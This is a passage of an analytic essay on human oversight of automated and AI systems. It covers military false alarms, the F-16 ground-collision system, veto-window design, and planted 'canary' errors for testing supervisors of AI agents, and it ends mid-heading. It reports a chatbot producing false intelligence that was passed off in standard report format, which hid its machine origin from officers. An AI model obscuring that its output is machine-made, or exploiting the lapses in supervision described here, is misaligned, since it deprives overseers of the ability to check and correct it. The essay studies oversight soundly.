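Five minutes is far longer than any window in the earlier model, which suggests time was not the main problem. Dekker and Woods described controllers who hesitated because they couldn't tell what an intervention would do. The staff may have been in a similar position, since a ceasefire during a real missile attack could leave ships undefended. Everyone may also have assumed someone else was giving the order.

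### The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces showed a large Soviet attack. A 1981 US General Accounting Office report explained that the data came from a test scenario that had entered the live warning system.

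No weapon would have launched by default. Officers evaluated a warning through a series of telephone conferences, each bringing in more senior people, and only the last would have involved the president. This warning reached the second conference. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Meanwhile, in a check that took about six minutes, officers asked the radar sites and satellite stations for their raw data, which showed no attack.

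On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, caused a false missile warning. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command centres to confirm that the lines worked, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the other centres saw changing and inconsistent numbers of missiles, first 2 and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers at NORAD found that none of the sensors had detected anything. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

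In both years, the check was independent because the errors entered the system after the sensors, so operators could expose them by looking at data directly from the radars and satellites. The inconsistent numbers also helped in 1980, since the size of a real attack would not rise and fall from one moment to the next.

In a well-known story based on later recollections, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night to report thousands of incoming missiles, and Brzezinski was about to phone Carter when a second call cancelled the alarm. The story fits the alarm of 3 June 1980, which came in the early hours, better than the 1979 alarm. Writers often link it to the 1979 alarm, but that one happened in mid-morning in Washington.

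### What rested on Stanislav Petrov

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the Soviet centre that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported the launch of one American missile and then four more, with high confidence. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

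Petrov's job was to evaluate the warning and report it to people who would advise those in charge. He had no authority to launch anything, and his silence would not have started a launch, although the popular version is that he prevented a nuclear war by refusing to press a button. In some accounts, the computers also passed the warning up the chain of command automatically.

He had little independent evidence. Staff watching the satellite images could see no rocket plumes, but the lighting made this inconclusive. Ground radars showed nothing either, though real missiles would not have come within their range for some minutes. In later interviews he said he also doubted the warning because a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and because the satellite system was new and, in his view, not ready. Even so, he put his certainty at only about 50-50.

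In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed that one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, arguing that a decision to launch would have required confirmation from several systems, including ground radars. This is a credible description of the rules, and the radars would have detected no missiles whatever Petrov reported. But Russia had an interest in presenting its system as safe, and frightened leaders might not have followed the rules. US-Soviet relations were very bad after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before the false alarm, killing 269 people.

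Most of what the public knows about that night comes from Petrov and his former commander, General Yuri Votintsev, who described the event in the 1990s. Soviet records that would show what the General Staff saw and believed are not public. The evidence supports the claim that Petrov removed one serious source of pressure towards a catastrophic decision, which is a smaller claim than the popular one. Nobody can say how many other safeguards would have held without him.

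### The false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported a newer kind of error for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

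Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, learned how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation.

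The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Readers tend to have some doubt about a chatbot's answer, but a report in the usual format looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources. The officers who received the report had no sign that its conclusion came from a machine, so they could not apply any caution they had about such conclusions.

It's unclear whether this was a success for human oversight, because the public accounts don't say what prompted officials to look again. A routine check before any boarding would be reassuring because it would probably work next time, but if one officer happened to know something about the cargo, officials were lucky. It's also not known which chatbot the analyst used, what the ship was actually carrying, or how long the report circulated before anyone questioned it.

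The evidence for this case is also thin. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and the other news reports repeat CNN's account, so they do not independently confirm it. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war", but that is a judgement about what China would have done.

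### The cases side by side

The table lists the cases in the order of the discussion. "Nothing" in the third column means the weapon or operation needed a person's decision to go ahead.

| Case | What the machine reported | If nobody acted | Time available | Independent evidence | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile approaching | Nothing, in the British account; automatic firing, in others | About 1 minute | IFF check, which failed; no wider air picture | Fired |
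| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile approaching | Nothing while launchers were on standby; automatic firing once ready | Not public | Another battery, with the same false track | Readied the launchers or ordered a launch |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Nothing | 3 min 40 s | Correct data on the ship's own screens | Misread the data and fired |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Target apparently approaching Tehran | Nothing | Under 1 minute | Command centre, which the operator could not reach | Fired twice |
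| Gettysburg, 2024 | Anti-ship missile approaching | Nothing before the captain's order; afterwards the engagement continued | Almost 5 minutes after the first sign of error | Friendly symbols and a radio call | Fired; staff gave no order to stop |
| NORAD, 1979 | Large Soviet attack | Nothing | Minutes | Raw data from radars and satellites | Raised the alert, checked and stood down |
| NORAD, 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | Nothing | Minutes | Sensors that had detected nothing | Raised the alert, checked and stood down |
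| Petrov, 1983 | Five missiles | Nothing | Minutes | Satellite images and radars, both inconclusive | Reported a false alarm |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Nuclear components on board | Preparations continued; boarding needed an order | Not public | Not public | Prepared to board, then checked and stopped |

Only the two Patriot cases may have involved a machine that would fire unless somebody stopped it, and the sources disagree about both. The last minutes of the Gettysburg case were similar, except that the ship's crew, rather than a machine, would fire unless somebody stopped them.

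### Default, second sensor or expectation of attack?

One explanation of this record is that people stop a machine's error when the default is to do nothing and they can check a second sensor, but make the error worse when they expect an attack. Some parts of this explanation are better supported than others.

The default predicts very little about the outcome in these cases. If we exclude the F/A-18, where the accounts conflict, and accept the British account of the Tornado, the first shot or the operation needed somebody's decision in all eight remaining cases. Four of the eight still ended in a shootdown. A default of inaction guards against a supervisor who is absent or overloaded, but the people in those four cases were at their posts and convinced that they had to act.

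A second sensor does better if it is free of the error that affected the first, as NORAD's radars were and the second Patriot battery probably was not. If a sensor raises a false alarm once in 100 occasions, two independent sensors would do so together once in 10,000. Two sensors that share a cause of error could still do so once in 100, and their agreement would make the operators more confident. The evidence must also reach the person who decides, and that person must believe it. The crew of the Vincennes had correct data in front of them but still shot down the airliner.

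Expectation is the explanation that best fits the shootdowns. All five happened during fighting or within hours of an attack, and in each the crew reported the kind of threat they expected. Expecting an attack can bias a crew, but it is also a legitimate reason to give a warning more weight. Suppose a certain warning is 1,000 times as likely during a real attack as at other times. If the chance of an attack is one in a million, the warning raises it to only about 0.1%. If the chance is already one in 100, the same warning raises it to 91%. A NORAD officer in peacetime should therefore doubt a warning that a ship's crew should believe just after dodging a volley of missiles.

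Operators more often erred in what they thought they should expect. The Patriot crews were waiting for missiles, though friendly aircraft outnumbered missiles by thousands to one. The Gettysburg's crew was under attack but also close to its own carrier, where returning jets were routine. Petrov used expectation more carefully. He served at a time of great tension, but he had a definite idea of what an American first strike would look like, and five missiles did not match it.

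Nine cases are too few to separate these causes, because the causes occur together. The air-defence crews expected an attack, had little time, worked in small groups, and in several cases thought they would die if they waited. The nuclear-warning officers had more colleagues to call, more sensors to check and no authority to fire, and they knew that a wrong response could end in nuclear war. Any of these differences could explain much of the contrast. The Chinese ship fits neither group, since officials caught that error during a war.

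### Remembered saves and unrecorded failures

How these cases became known also distorts the comparison. A wrong shootdown leaves wreckage and usually leads to an inquiry, but few people hear about an operator who recognises a false track and holds fire. Nuclear warnings have the opposite bias. The famous cases are all false alarms that did not lead to a launch, because a launch could have left no one to record it. Comparing the known cases therefore makes air-defence crews look worse, and nuclear officers better, than a full record might.

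A 1980 report by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater gives part of NORAD's record. In the 18 months to June 1980, NORAD held 147 conferences to evaluate a possible threat, about two a week, and another 3,703 routine ones. Officers dismissed them all without a launch. No real attack occurred, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had the same record. Neither this record nor Petrov's one correct call can therefore show how well the officers involved could tell a real attack from an error.

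The public record of the Patriot's engagements in Iraq has the reverse problem, because it includes the targets crews hit but no count of the false tracks they saw and rejected. Crews that fired at everything the computer called a missile would also have hit the nine real missiles and the two jets, so we can't judge how well the crews told real missiles from false tracks.

Other near misses suggest the error count is also too low. On 25 March 2003, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery's radar. Nobody was hurt. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the Patriot had engaged the wrong targets in at least two exercises before the war, including a March 2000 evaluation in which it targeted friendly aircraft twice. Hawley mentions reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War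 and writes that similar errors still occurred in tests of upgraded software, mainly when events departed from the script.

False intelligence like the report about the Chinese ship may be even harder to count. Boarding the ship would have revealed its cargo, but an air strike based on a false report can destroy the evidence that the report was wrong. If a false report only places a company or a person under suspicion, nobody may ever check it. CNN's sources described the one case in which somebody rechecked the intelligence in time and somebody later talked. The number of similar reports that went unnoticed is unknown and can't be estimated from this case.

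## Designs that make a veto more effective and how to test one

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is one clear success for a machine that acts unless a person stops it. When the jet is about to hit the ground, the system takes over, pulls up and returns control to the pilot, who can cancel the manoeuvre. It is meant to prevent crashes in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft but the pilot has passed out, lost track of which way is up or become absorbed in another task. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes cause 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

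Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes the rescue of a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor, in another jet, called "Two recover" over the radio but could do nothing else. The jet rolled upright and climbed less than four seconds before the student would have died.

### How the F-16 system chooses its moment

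The computer predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It allows for how sharply the jet can manoeuvre and waits until almost the last moment when levelling the wings and pulling up at 5 g would still clear the ground.

Earlier designers tried to avoid unwanted interventions by setting a height above the ground. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Auto GCAS team used time instead. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit, and rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Pilots stop regarding a takeover as a nuisance shortly before the last point where a full-strength recovery would clear the ground. The team called the time between these two points the "nuisance budget". A takeover within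 it saves the jet without annoying the pilot. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot, told Aviation Today (2018) that testing put the pilot's last chance to react at 1.5 seconds.

This timing makes the pilot's inaction informative. A pump operator who lets a countdown expire may have agreed or left the room. A pilot who hasn't pulled up by the threshold is almost certainly unconscious, disoriented or distracted, and pulling up is right in all three cases.

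The team also ranked its goals: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions. It aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crashes that had happened before, and accepted that the system would miss some. Pilots can switch the system off, so it might protect nobody if it annoyed them. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. The interviews are good evidence that these pilots found the system acceptable, but they don't show how often it intervenes unwantedly in service.

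### What the saves show

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli division repeated the higher count in December when she announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Both organisations helped develop the system, so neither count is independent. But individual saves are fairly easy to check. The student's instructor could not tell at first whether the student had woken up in time, but a recording of the cockpit display showed that the system had activated.

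The saves are weaker evidence that the pilot's veto works, because the system succeeds by rarely being wrong, not by having pilots catch its errors. The unconscious student could not have vetoed anything, and 1.5 seconds is too short for a pilot to check a computer's reasoning.

The designers also restricted how pilots can interfere. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, quotes Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, as saying that a pilot's input in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. During a recovery, the system therefore ignores attempts to roll or yaw but lets the pilot pull up harder. To cancel the recovery, he must press a switch on the control stick or push the stick with 19 pounds of force. This prevents him from partly interfering by accident but still lets him stop the recovery deliberately. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance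 Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists the pilot's ability to intervene under "do no harm", along with avoiding injury to the pilot and damage to the aircraft.

Several conditions made the default safe. The task is narrow, with one manoeuvre for one kind of emergency. The error is clear, because flying into the ground is wrong on any mission and the map shows where the ground is. A conscious pilot is already following the flight, so he doesn't have to reconstruct the situation before he responds. With the water utility's program, an error may not be clear, and the operator may not already be following events.

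The results can change a lot when the error is less clear. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* tested another such system, part of a NASA software architecture. It prevented 98.5% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But when the researchers ran it on records of more than 8,000 real flights, it activated unnecessarily at least once in over 30% of them, especially around airports. Pilots descend on purpose there, so a path that leads to the ground is not good evidence of a mistake.

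### Longer windows and earlier warnings

If a program will sometimes be wrong, its supervisor needs time to check it. The F-16 team's method of measuring people first also works for setting a veto window. A utility could show trained operators realistic announcements, time those who check the evidence and reach the right answer, and add the time the stop command takes to work. The window should be long enough for the slower people in that group.

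Each second added to the veto window stops fewer wrong actions than the one before. In the earlier model, 95% of responses finish within 27 seconds and 99% within 38. If 20 of 1,000 announced actions are wrong, extending the window from 27 to 38 seconds stops about half of one additional wrong action, on average. It also delays the 980 correct actions by a total of three hours. That may not matter for routine maintenance, but it is a serious drawback if the actions are meant to deal with burst mains.

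An early warning can give the supervisor more time without delaying the action. US investigators of the 2013 crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco considered a low-speed warning that would have sounded about 11 seconds before impact. A NASA document quotes their conclusion that the crew would have needed more time. Recovering an airliner takes longer than pressing Stop, but the case shows that an accurate warning can come too late.

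On the F-16's display, two arrowheads move together as the jet approaches the point where the system takes over, and the test pilots said this helped them anticipate the takeover. At the utility, a message such as "pump 3 may shut down" could appear 20 seconds before a 10-second countdown starts. If the operator started checking immediately, she would have 30 seconds in all, and in the model she would stop 54% of wrong actions instead of 20%.

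The drawback is that some warnings are not followed by an action. Suppose five agents produce one abandoned warning for every real announcement, and each warning takes as long to check as an announcement. The supervisor's load doubles, and the share of messages she misses for lack of time rises from 25% to 40%. Lyons and colleagues also caution that pilots could use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

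### When silence should mean stop

The system should do nothing without the supervisor's approval when running a wrong action unseen would do more expected harm than holding back a right one. If 2% of announced actions are wrong, a wrong action must do more than 49 times as much harm as a blocked correct one (98/2) to justify this default. Cutting off a hospital's water might meet that threshold, while restarting a spare pump probably wouldn't.

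How grave an action is doesn't settle whether a system should wait for approval, because inaction can be just as grave. The F-16 system would let unconscious pilots die if it waited. Participants in the seminar that Langer and colleagues report similarly asked whether a self-driving car has a safe state and can always reach it. Stopping in a fast lane may be more dangerous than continuing.

Requiring approval also holds up correct work. If the supervisor fails to look at 20% of 1,000 proposals, the system holds back 4 wrong actions and 196 right ones. She will then have a long queue and be strongly tempted to clear it by habit. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose keeping approval for decisions that need human judgement. They don't measure the effect of this design principle, but it fits the earlier calculation, in which habitual approval was hardly better than a veto.

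### A second reviewer with different evidence

A second reviewer helps most if she can catch errors that don't show up in the first reviewer's evidence. The earlier model roughly estimates the difference for a 30-second window. It assumes that either person can stop the action and that neither is less attentive because the other is there.

| Arrangement | Wrong actions stopped |
|---|---|
| One supervisor | 54% |
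| Two supervisors, misled by the same evidence | 66% |
| Two supervisors with independent evidence and judgement | 79% |
| Two independent supervisors who must both object | 29% |

In the second row, the extra person only makes it more likely that somebody looks in time. If both people rely on the same broken pressure sensor, they will both accept the shutdown. The two Patriot batteries with the same false track had this problem in 2003.

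The assumption about attention is optimistic, since two-person crews in the cockpit experiments missed as many errors as people working alone. Having reviewers use separate screens and decide separately might reduce this problem. Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer shouldn't benefit when the AI's work goes through.

A second reviewer costs the utility another salary and also increases false stops. If each reviewer independently vetoes 5% of correct actions, the two together stop almost 10%. Requiring both to object would reduce false stops to 0.25%, but it would also let most wrong actions through (last row of the table).

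### Fewer windows and fresher supervisors

Limiting the number of veto windows per hour reduces how many announcements a supervisor misses because she is busy checking another. If each check takes 40 seconds and each window lasts only that long, she still misses about 12% of announcements at a limit of 12 an hour. Ten agents that together make 60 announcements an hour would exceed that limit by 48.

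A limit needs a rule for the actions that exceed it, in this case the other 48. Holding them slows the work, and sending them to other supervisors costs money. Letting them run without a window would make the supervisor's record look better while removing oversight from most of the actions. The operator's report should also count the actions over the limit.

To counter fatigue and boredom, Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, shifts that spread long tasks over several people, and alternating between work with and without AI. Doing some of the work by hand could also preserve the skill needed to judge the machine. These are reasonable inferences from research on vigilance and skill loss, but Mitchell and colleagues don't test them on people who supervise agents.

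After every handover, the new supervisor needs time to learn what has been happening. In Porat and colleagues' tests, a single operator took 3.5 minutes to settle into a mission. If a control-room supervisor needs as long, the person in charge would still be settling in for 12% of a half-hour shift, compared with 3% of a two-hour shift. Overlapping the shifts would solve this but require more staff.

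Rotation won't address every cause of disengagement. In the three-month study by Faas and colleagues, tutors disliked the repetitive reviewing and couldn't see whether their corrections had any effect. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, but they still doubted that their work mattered, and the researchers concluded that no change to the screen could remove those doubts. It would probably help veto holders to learn afterwards what the stopped action would have done.

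### Why the veto rate is not enough

A company that has made these changes still needs to know whether its supervisors stop wrong actions. The easiest number to collect is the veto rate, the share of announced actions that they stop. It mixes three quantities:

veto rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of actions that are wrong, h is the share of wrong actions that the supervisor vetoes, and f is the share of correct actions that she vetoes. Two invented stations show how little the total reveals:

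| For every 1,000 actions | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong actions vetoed | 9 | 9 |
| Correct actions vetoed | 1 | 1 |
| Veto rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong actions that go through | 1 | 41 |

A manager who sees only the veto rate can't distinguish Station A, which has good automation and an attentive supervisor, from Station B, which has poor automation and a supervisor who misses more than four-fifths of the errors. A falling veto rate is just as ambiguous, as with the figures for Anthropic's own staff.

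### Planting wrong actions

The company can measure h directly by announcing actions it knows to be wrong and counting how many the supervisor vetoes. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries, and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, rotation or retraining for the supervisor.

The planted actions should appear at random times, look like ordinary announcements, and cover the kinds of errors that the program actually makes. They must also be harmless if the supervisor misses them, so the controller has to block them without relying on her. The company should check that this block works before the test starts, because in 1979 a test scenario entered NORAD's live warning system and caused a false alarm.

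Planted errors show only how often a supervisor fails to stop a bad action. To count the good actions she wrongly stopped, someone with more time and evidence than she had must review her vetoes of real actions. Reviewing a random sample of the actions she let through would show whether real errors resemble the planted ones.

The system should also log whether she opened the announcement, which readings she called up and how long she spent on them. Suppose she opened the evidence for 50 of 100 planted errors and vetoed 20 of those 50, or 40%. The 50 errors she didn't open are a reason to have fewer veto windows or a better alert, and the 30 she opened but didn't veto are a reason to improve the evidence or give her more training or time. The log can't prove that she paid attention, but an unopened graph is good evidence that she didn't check it.

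Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for trends in this data, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the records to judge staff rather than to improve oversight.

### What 20 vetoes out of 100 can establish

If 100 planted wrong actions yield 20 vetoes, the best estimate of h is 20%. Chance could easily have produced a few more or fewer. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is:

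[h + z²/2n ± z√(h(1−h)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With h = 0.20, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval for the share of errors vetoed runs from about 13% to 29%. The supervisor therefore misses between 71% and 87% of errors like these. That is precise enough to conclude that the veto is weak, but not to detect a modest improvement after a design change. With 80 vetoes out of 400 errors, the interval would narrow to between 16% and 24%.

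The formula assumes that every planted error has the same chance of being vetoed, independent of the others. If the 100 errors went to five supervisors and one of them made most of the 20 vetoes, the interval would be too narrow for estimating how often other supervisors would veto errors.

The estimate also helps interpret the veto rate. Suppose supervisors stop 1% of real actions, and a review shows that they stop 0.1% of the correct ones. Rearranging the earlier equation gives p = (veto rate − f)/(h − f), or about 4.5%. Of every 1,000 real actions, about 45 are wrong and 36 of those go through, so this case resembles station B even though the 1% veto rate looked reassuring. Across the interval for h, the number that go through ranges from about 22 to 59, and uncertainty in the other two rates would widen that range.

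A station that announces 20 actions a day and plants one error for every 100 of them will need 500 days to collect 100 results. Planting ten times as many errors would cut that to 50 days, but errors would then be much more common than in ordinary service, which could make the supervisor more willing to object.

### When supervisors expect a test

People who know they are being tested will probably perform better than they do in normal service. Because they expect something to be wrong, they look more often and demand less evidence before they object. That may be why Hancock's forewarned pilots did so well. A utility that tests its operators every first Monday would measure their performance only when they expect a test.

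Supervisors may also learn to look only for the kinds of error the company plants, especially if their pay depends on the score, and the score could then overstate how many real errors they catch. The score can also be too low, because someone who thinks an odd announcement is a test may not bother to stop it.

A company can tell supervisors that it plants errors and still get a valid measurement if the tests run all year and nobody can tell planted errors from real ones. Any extra caution then applies to real errors too. The result applies only while the tests continue. To check whether supervisors treat both kinds of error alike, the company can compare the veto rate for planted errors with the rate for real errors that reviewers identify afterwards.

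## What counts as meaningful oversight in ethics and law

If a test with planted errors shows that a supervisor stops 54% of wrong actions, we still need a standard for deciding whether that is enough to say that a person oversees the system. Philosophers and lawmakers have proposed different standards, usually with the words "meaningful" or "effective".

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

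*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. It defines an overseer as effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The last column of the table applies them to the pump operator.

| Condition | What it requires | How the pump operator could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects | Her Stop button doesn't work |
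| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk | Her screen shows only the program's conclusion |
| Self-control | She can choose any available course of action and follow through | She is too exhausted to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce risks, with due regard for other people's interests | Her bonus depends on never interrupting the program |

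Anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A worker who presses a stop button by reflex still has self-control in their sense, but someone whose job is too dull for any normal person to stay attentive lacks it, even if she has done nothing wrong.

These conditions fit the earlier model of the veto window fairly well. The chance that the operator looks depends on her self-control and intentions, the chance that she judges correctly depends on her epistemic access, and the chance that she finishes in time depends on her causal power. The model multiplies these chances, so even a perfect stop button can't make up for a screen that lacks the information she needs.

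All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much is enough. They warn that having only a few seconds to react can undermine epistemic access, and that a split-second window can also remove causal power, but they don't set a minimum.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, are less concerned with the person at the button. They want to make sure that someone remains responsible for what an autonomous system does, and they look for that person anywhere from the design office to the control room. They propose two necessary conditions:

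- **Tracking.** The system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices separate people from the result.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects.

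Tracking depends partly on how the system would behave in situations that haven't occurred. If a commander doesn't want to strike a building with children inside, the system must detect children when they are there, not report them when they aren't, and change its behaviour accordingly. A record of correct strikes is therefore not enough to show tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but researchers found that it relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

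A system can satisfy the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of people other than its operator, such as designers, commanders or the legislators who made the rules.

### Three cases

Suppose a crew has ten seconds to stop a weapon from firing, the time writers often give for the Patriot. The crew has causal power if the stop command works fast enough, but it may not have epistemic access. It might learn enough from a friendly aircraft's identification code on the screen, but without one, ten seconds is too short to call headquarters or watch whether the object changes course.

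What the crew can do in ten seconds matters less under tracking and tracing. The weapon's criteria must distinguish missiles from friendly aircraft across the situations the weapon is likely to encounter. Someone, perhaps the officer who switched on the automatic mode, must also understand how often the weapon confuses the two and expect to answer for the result.

The second case is Lavender, software that the Israeli army reportedly used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said the software marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and the army knew it was wrong in about one case in ten. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

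The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law.

By the officers' account, this was prior approval, which is stricter than a veto, and it still fails Sterz and colleagues' test. The officer had causal power because he could refuse. But he lacked epistemic access, because checking a target's sex can't reveal that the software has marked the wrong man.

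Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions give a less clear result. If the relevant reasons are those in the law of armed conflict, which requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from fighters, software that is wrong this often and checked so little fails their tracking condition. But they also discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with that law. They hold that her attack is under meaningful human control, because the weapon serves her reasons and everyone can trace the attack to her. If commanders knew Lavender's error rate and accepted it, their control could be "meaningful" in the same sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence because they regard control as necessary for acceptable behaviour but not sufficient. On the army's account, the answer depends on what the analysts' examinations involved, and the records that would show this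 are not public.

The third case, a coding agent's permission prompt, does best on causal power and time. The agent waits, and the programmer can refuse or propose something else. She also has epistemic access if the prompt shows the actual command and she can read it. Her intentions are more doubtful. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts when the overseer also uses the system to get work done, as a programmer with a deadline does every day.

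An agent's behavior could still track a programmer's reasons even if she approves every action by habit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that designers can improve control by changing a machine's surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars lanes without cyclists. If the programmer wants customer records kept safe, a sandbox that keeps the agent away from them improves her control in the same way.

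The tracing condition is harder to satisfy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap in which programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, the company that sells a coding agent may know how often it fails and expect users to check its work, while users accept that duty but overestimate the agent's reliability. In that case, nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

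### Good rules and no time to judge

The two accounts disagree most sharply about a system whose rules are good but whose operator can't judge individual actions. A hypothetical example is a ship's missile defence that fires only in a sector closed to all aircraft, and only at objects that approach faster than an airliner can fly. The captain wrote these rules, tested them and accepts responsibility for them. A sailor has three seconds to veto each shot.

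The sailor is not an effective overseer, because she can't learn anything useful in three seconds. But the defence may be under meaningful human control through the captain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly reject the view that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They also reject the opposite view, that following existing military targeting procedures is enough, because they doubt commanders can currently assess everything about an autonomous weapon that those procedures would require.

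Sterz and colleagues can partly agree, since they say their definition also fits other roles in the development and use of AI, so the captain could be the effective overseer. But his knowledge dates from when he wrote the rules. If a damaged friendly jet strays into the closed sector at high speed, he doesn't know, and the sailor can't find out in time. The control is only as good as the captain's forecast of what would enter the sector. A three-second veto adds almost nothing to that control, and an accurate description of the ship's safeguards would leave it out.

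### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Green found that most evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt.

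The policies that call for "meaningful" oversight don't define it, but according to Green, they usually require that overseers understand the algorithm, be free to override it, and not rely on it too much. He objects that judges are already free to override risk scores, and often do so in ways that lock up more people and widen racial disparities. He also cites the evidence, described earlier, that explanations and training often fail to prevent over-reliance.

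Some regulators' guidance treats decisions as fully automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. Such a rule can do harm when the algorithm is good. If 2% of a program's actions are wrong, a perfect supervisor objects to only those. A supervisor who must object to 5% of all actions to prove she is paying attention has to stop at least three correct actions for every two wrong ones.

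Green illustrates the second flaw with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score can improve decisions only by changing them, so it is useless if it may only accompany decisions judges would have made anyway. If the court didn't trust the score to change decisions for the better, he thinks it should have barred judges from using it.

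Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, because people have caught errors in some settings. Green himself cites a case in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of a child-welfare screening tool's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues argue that clear conditions would help separate such cases from those where oversight is only nominal, and that nobody should dismiss oversight before defining it.

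Another reply is that weak oversight is still better than none, but that depends on what the agency would do without the oversight rule. Suppose an algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong and its overseer stops 54 of the errors, leaving 46. If the agency would otherwise run the algorithm unsupervised, the overseer prevents 54 errors. If it would otherwise have kept human caseworkers who would make 30 errors, the promise of oversight has added 16 errors by making the algorithm acceptable. The second flaw Green identifies is serious in the latter case. Which case applies to an agency is a factual question, and he doesn't settle it for most of the 41 policies.

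Green would make an agency justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval before using it. He doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone, and he accepts that research might improve oversight. The remaining disagreement is largely about who must provide evidence and when. A utility would meet much of his demand if it tested its operators with planted errors before switching from requiring their approval to giving them a veto.

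### What current rules require

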